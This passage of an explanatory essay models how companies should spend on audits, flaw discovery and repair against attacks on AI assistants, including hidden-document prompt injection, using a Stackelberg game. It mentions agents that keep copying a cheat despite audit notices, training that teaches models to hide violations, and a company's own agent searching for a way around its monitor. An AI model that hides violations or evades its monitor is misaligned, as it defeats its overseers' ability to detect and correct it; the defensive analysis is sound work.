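For an AI model in training, a penalty is a lower score that makes the penalised behaviour less likely. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only in this sense. Once training ends, the model no longer changes, so a deployed agent can respond to audits only through what it reads, such as an instruction that mentions a 41% audit rate. Even then, it responds only if its training has made it heed such warnings. In Vaid's experiments, most agents still copied a cheat after reading a notice that an audit had penalised it. The notice had some effect, but far less than the theory predicts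 for an agent that expects the same penalty.

Penalties during training can also teach a model to hide its violations. If this lowers the chance that an inspection catches a violation from 50% to 25%, the company has to inspect 80% of actions instead of 40%. If the chance falls below 20%, even inspecting every action would not be enough. A company that trains on its audit results should therefore keep some audits out of training and use them only to measure how well it still detects violations.

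Many harmful actions are mistakes, which penalties don't deter. If an agent makes a harmful mistake in 1% of its actions regardless of the audit rate, then with the numbers above, each audit costs 1 and prevents an average loss of 0.1. Inspecting every action is worthwhile only if the mistake rate exceeds 10%. Below that, the company needs only enough audits to notice if the rate rises.

The right audit rate thus depends on whether an agent responds to audits, which a company can test. It could run two groups of identical agents on similar work, tell one group that 10% of its actions will be audited and the other that 60% will be, and audit at those rates. It would then compare violations per audited action, because more audits find more violations even when the agents behave the same. If both groups break the rule equally often, the higher rate adds no deterrence.

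## How much to spend on finding and on repairing

A security budget can pay for audits, for agents that search for flaws, or for people who respond to break-ins. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) ask how much a defender should spend on finding flaws and how much on repairing them. They focus mainly on AI systems such as an assistant that reads documents and uses tools, where an attack can be an instruction hidden in a document. They first ask the simpler question of whether a company that keeps testing and repairing will ever block every attack.

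### Covering a fixed set of attacks

Suppose there are *N* possible attacks on the assistant, and each round of tests finds each open attack with probability at least ε. The company repairs whatever it finds before the next round, and no later change undoes a repair.

An attack then stays open for *t* rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^*t*. The chance that at least one of the *N* attacks is still open can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, *N*(1 − ε)^*t*, which is at most *N*e^(−ε*t*). To bring this down to a small number δ, the company needs

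*t* = ln(*N*/δ)/ε rounds.

With 1,000 attacks and ε = 1%, about 990 rounds give a 95% chance of having blocked them all. With a million attacks, it takes about 1,680. The increase is this small only if ε stays the same. If each round tries one attack at random, ε is 1/*N*, and the two figures become about 9,900 and 16.8 million.

The hardest attack to find can determine how long the work takes. If one of the 1,000 attacks has a 0.01% chance per round of being found and the others have 1%, the company needs about 30,000 rounds to reach the same 95%. If its tests can never find that attack, ε is zero and there is no guarantee.

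Testing can also decrease too quickly. Suppose the chance of finding a certain attack is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. The probability that the attack is still undiscovered after *t* rounds is 1/(*t* + 1), so the company will find it eventually. But if the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% chance that the company never finds it. Majumdar and Chavan prove that eventual discovery is certain if the chances in successive rounds add up to infinity. A company that hardly ever uses its human testers may not meet this condition.

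Repairs also have to last. If each repaired attack has a 0.1% chance per round of working again, and ε is 1%, about 91 of the 1,000 attacks will be open at any time, however long the company continues. A repaired attack can start working again when further training weakens a model's earlier protection. Other repairs never reach users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses security fixes that a project has added to its main code but not to a released version.

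To catch updates that undo earlier repairs, Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing list of attacks that every new version of a filter must block. A second list contains harmless requests that each version must let through, because a filter could otherwise pass by blocking everything.

### When new attacks keep arriving

The guarantee fails if the set of attacks keeps growing. A model that accepts longer conversations is open to attacks that are too long for shorter ones, and each new tool makes more attacks possible. Suppose ten new attacks become possible every week, and the company has a 20% chance per week of finding each open one. It will eventually find every attack, after five weeks on average. But about 50 are open at the start of a typical week, and at least one is almost always open. If the company doubles its weekly chance to 40%, about 25 are still open at the start of a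 typical week.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no fixed set of guardrails, the rules that decide which requests a model accepts, can stop every malicious request. Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because a guardrail that blocks all requests would stop every malicious one. For guardrails that let useful requests through, Vassilev recommends continually searching for new attacks and updating the rules.

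This is compatible with the result for growing sets. If the list of attacks is endless and the company blocks one a day, in order, its defence is always incomplete, but every attack is eventually blocked.

A company can still get a complete guarantee for a fixed part of the set, such as conversations up to a certain length. The guarantee helps only if the company refuses longer conversations, because otherwise attackers will use those.

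### Repairs that cover a family of attacks

Many attacks are variations on one idea, and a good repair blocks all of them. Suppose each round tries one of *N* attacks at random. When *k* attacks are still open, a round hits one of them with probability *k*/*N*, so the next discovery takes *N*/*k* rounds on average. If each repair blocks only one attack, adding up these waits gives an average total of

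*N*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*).

For 1,000 attacks, the formula gives about 7,500 rounds. If the attacks belong to 50 families of 20 and each repair blocks a whole family, *N* becomes 50 and the total falls to about 225 rounds.

The saving is much smaller if one family is rare. If 999 attacks belong to one family and the last is unlike the others, finding that last one still takes 1,000 rounds on average. If a repair blocks its family only half the time, and a failed repair does no harm, the company needs about twice as many rounds.

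### The attacker's best response

These results don't say how much testing is worth paying for. For that, Majumdar and Chavan use a Stackelberg game about a single flaw. The company first chooses how fast it finds the flaw and how fast it ends a break-in. The attacker sees both choices and decides how much effort to put into the search. The game uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
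|---|---|---|
| *a* | Attacker's search effort | Attacker's choice |
| *r* | Attacker's search rate per unit of effort | 1 a year |
| *v* | Attacker's gain from a year of using the flaw | $1 million |
| *c* | Attacker's cost per unit of effort | $10,000 |
| *m* | Company's search rate | 4 a year |
| μ | Company's repair rate after a break-in | 4 a year |

A repair rate of 4 a year means a break-in lasts three months on average. It is worth *v*/μ to the attacker, or $250,000 here.

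The attacker finds the flaw at a rate of *ra*. By the race formula, the attacker is first with probability *ra*/(*ra* + *m*), and so has an average profit of

(*v*/μ) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *ca*.

One more unit of effort raises the average gain by *vrm*/(μ(*ra* + *m*)²) and costs *c*. The attacker should add effort until the two are equal. Writing θ for *vr*/*c*, this happens when

*ra* + *m* = √(θ*m*/μ), or *a* = (√(θ*m*/μ) − *m*)/*r*.

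If this gives a negative *a*, the best effort is zero. The company therefore deters the attacker completely when

*m*μ ≥ θ.

At that point even the first unit of effort costs at least as much as it earns. Below it, the company finds the flaw first with probability *m*/(*ra* + *m*), which equals √(*m*μ/θ), so the chance of a break-in is

*P* = 1 − √(*m*μ/θ).

In the example, θ is 100 and *m*μ is 16, so *P* is 60%. The attacker buys six units of effort for $60,000 and makes an average profit of $90,000.

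If the attacker's search becomes ten times more productive, θ rises to 1,000 and the chance of success, *P*, rises to 87%. The attacker also needs only 2.8 units of effort, less than half as much as before. To bring *P* back to 60%, the company has to raise *m*μ tenfold, for instance by making both discovery and repair a little over three times as fast.

The chance of a break-in depends only on the product *m*μ, but the damage also depends on the individual values of *m* and μ. *P* is 60% both when *m* = 16 and μ = 1 and when *m* = 1 and μ = 16. However, the average time that the attacker can use the flaw, counting failed attacks as zero, is about seven months in the first case and two weeks in the second.

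A company can't judge its defence by how hard attackers try. If it keeps μ at 4 and raises *m* from 1 to 6.25, the attacker's effort rises from 4 units to 6.25, even though the chance of a break-in falls from 80% to 50%. As *m* rises further, effort falls, reaching zero at *m* = 25. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra (2022) found the same rise and fall in an earlier model. They call the defensive effort at which the attacker gives up the "Price of Deterrence".

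### When more spending is worthwhile

Deterrence may cost more than it saves. Let *L* be the company's loss from a year-long break-in, here $4 million, and κ the cost of raising *m* by one a year. The company wants to minimise its spending on discovery plus its expected loss, which is (*L*/μ)*P*. Raising *m* by a small amount reduces that loss at a rate of

*L*/(2√(θμ*m*)).

This is $50,000 at the company's starting rate of *m* = 4, and it falls to *L*/(2θ), or $20,000, at the point of deterrence. If κ is $50,000 or more, the company should therefore spend nothing extra, and if κ is $20,000 or less, it should pay for full deterrence. Between these prices, it should buy partial protection. With κ = $25,000, the options look like this:

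| Company's search rate | Chance of a break-in | Extra spending | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a year | 60% | $0 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| 9 a year | 40% | $125,000 | $400,000 | $525,000 |
| 16 a year | 20% | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| 25 a year | 0% | $525,000 | $0 | $525,000 |

The best choice is 16 a year, and the company accepts a 20% chance of a break-in. It spends half of the $600,000 it would otherwise expect to lose. In an older model by Gordon and Loeb, in which attackers don't react, a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss. Ebel and Mitra found that this limit is generally too low against an attacker who does react.

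When attackers become more productive, it can make sense for the company to spend less on discovery. If θ rises to 1,000, raising *m* above 4 saves less than $16,000 per unit. Each unit costs $25,000, so the company should buy no extra discovery, even though its expected loss has grown to about $870,000. If AI also makes the company's own discovery ten times cheaper, the best choice of *m* is 160 a year, and the chance of a break-in returns to 20%. Whether the company should increase its search budget as attackers improve therefore depends heavily on whether its own search gets cheaper too.

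### Paying for discovery and repair together

The company can also pay for faster repair. Let η be the cost of raising μ by one a year. If both rates have to rise, the cheapest way to deter the attacker is to choose them so that κ*m* = ημ. When discovery and repair both cost $25,000 per unit, the company should raise both rates from 4 to 10, which costs $300,000. Deterring the attacker by raising only the discovery rate would cost $525,000.

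Partial protection is still slightly better. The best rates are about 6.5 for discovery and 9.8 for repair, and spending plus expected loss comes to about $290,000. The chance of a break-in is 20%, the same as with discovery alone, but the attacker can use the flaw for an average of about seven days instead of 18.

The 20% stays the same because the benefit of raising *m* depends only on the product *m*μ. As long as the company pays for more of both, the price of discovery determines that product and therefore *P*. If repair becomes cheaper, the company should buy more repair and less discovery, which makes break-ins shorter but no less frequent.

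Majumdar and Chavan calculated the best choice for 25,921 combinations of the two prices, in arbitrary units with both starting rates at 1, θ = 4 and *L* = 8. The company should spend nothing extra when κ is at least 2 and η at least 6. It should deter the attacker when κ is at most 1 or η at most 0.25. In between, it should pay for more discovery, faster repair or both. They also simulated one case of each kind:

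| Extra spending | Chance of a break-in | Average time the attacker can use the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.50 |
| Discovery only | 33% | 0.33 |
| Repair only | 36% | 0.22 |
| Both | 33% | 0.20 |
| Enough to deter | 0% | 0 |

The simulated results were all close to these calculated values, which confirms the algebra. They aren't evidence about real attackers, because the simulation drew its waiting times from the model itself and the parameters don't come from data.

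In another experiment, Majumdar and Chavan varied the attacker's cost. When attacks were very cheap (*c* = 0.125), the company did best by paying only for repair. Its total cost was 4.10, compared with 6.57 if it could pay only for discovery. At *c* = 0.6, deterrence was the best choice whether or not the company could also pay for repair, but it cost 2.58 with both options and 3.40 with discovery alone. From *c* = 4, the starting rates were enough to deter the attacker. The model therefore implies that if AI makes attacks cheaper, companies that can end a break-in quickly will have an advantage.

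### When both sides search faster

If *r* and *m* both become ten times larger, so do θ and *m*μ, and the chance of a break-in doesn't change. Equal speed-ups cancel in this model because the company closes a flaw the moment it finds it.

With a repair delay, they no longer cancel, because a faster attacker searches more before the repair, as in the race described earlier.

Delays are common in practice. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reports that its models found 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source software in the year to 2 November 2026. It had reported 5,087 of these to the software's maintainers, who, as far as it knew, had released repairs for 629, or about one in eight. Some of the reports were only days old, and some may have been wrong, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an independent check. Even a released repair doesn't protect users who haven't installed it.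 In May, Anthropic had said in its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update that progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than by finding them.

A company that maintains its own code may repair flaws much faster than volunteer maintainers do. The model assumes that flaws are repaired as soon as they are found, so spending on faster repairs has no value in it. A company with a backlog of known flaws should therefore not use the formulas to decide how much more to spend on finding flaws.

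### Several flaws and uneven rates

Real systems have more than one flaw. Suppose the same effort by the attacker can find any of four flaws, and the company finds each at a rate of *m*. The first unit of effort is then worth four times as much to the attacker, so deterrence requires *m*μ ≥ 4θ. The company has to double both rates to make up for the extra flaws.

It may also have to divide its attention among several systems. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a defender with a fixed capacity to process warnings from *N* equal systems. At the start of the contest, the effect of an attacker's extra investment relative to the defender's is

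*N*/(1 + γ(*N* − 1))

times what it would be for a single system. Here γ measures how much a warning from one system helps to detect attacks on the others. With ten systems, the factor is 10 if warnings don't help at all (γ = 0), 1.8 if γ is 0.5, and 1 if every warning is equally useful everywhere. Bono's model has no data behind it either, but it points to an option missing from the investment game, which is to connect the company's existing monitors.

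Constant rates are a strong assumption. If the company's tools miss one flaw in ten no matter how long they run, *m* is zero for those flaws, so *m*μ can't reach θ for them, however quickly the company finds the rest. An attacker still has a reason to search, even if it can't tell which flaws these are.

### Attackers who pay as they go

The attacker in the model pays for all effort at the start, however long the search takes. This suits the cost of building a tool, but people usually pay for AI agents as they run. Suppose instead that each unit of effort costs *k* per year of searching. If a unit finds the flaw at a rate of *r* a year and each success is worth *v*/μ, searching is profitable whenever *vr*/μ is greater than *k*. The company's search rate *m* no longer affects whether the attacker should search, because finding the flaw sooner reduces the attacker's average gain and average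 cost in the same proportion.

Finding flaws faster still lowers the chance that such an attacker, whose effort is limited in practice, will break in. But only repairing them faster can make the attacker give up.

Faster repair does little against a thief who copies everything within an hour. Ebel and Mitra assume a one-off gain of this kind. If the thief gains $250,000 from any successful break-in and pays for effort in advance, the company needs *m* ≥ 25 to deter the thief, whatever its repair rate. A company therefore has to know what its attackers want and how they pay for effort before it can tell whether discovery or repair will deter them.

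### What the attacker knows

Deterrence also requires the attacker to see the defence. Otherwise, as with audits, the attacker can expect the company to cut back once it has deterred everyone. Secret spending can still make break-ins less likely.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) models a defender who assigns guards to targets, as at Los Angeles airport. Under a condition on how guards can be assigned, the defender's best plan against an attacker who sees it is also a best response to one who doesn't. This result helps little here because the defender has a fixed number of guards and saves nothing by leaving them idle. It also often fails when an attacker can strike several targets, as someone with many AI agents could.

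Even an attacker who sees the defence and weighs the costs may not give up. Bono argues that when the prize is very large, a defence that detects complex attacks well leads the attacker to try simpler ones. An attacker may also choose another company, in which case part of the benefit of deterrence comes from shifting harm to that company.

The model fits a company's own AI agents least well. An agent looking for a way around its monitor doesn't pay for its computing time, so *c* is close to zero and θ is very large. The company can't afford enough discovery and repair to reach θ. For such an agent, the company should instead use the plain race formula with the agent's actual search rate, which the company can reduce by limiting how many attempts the agent can make.
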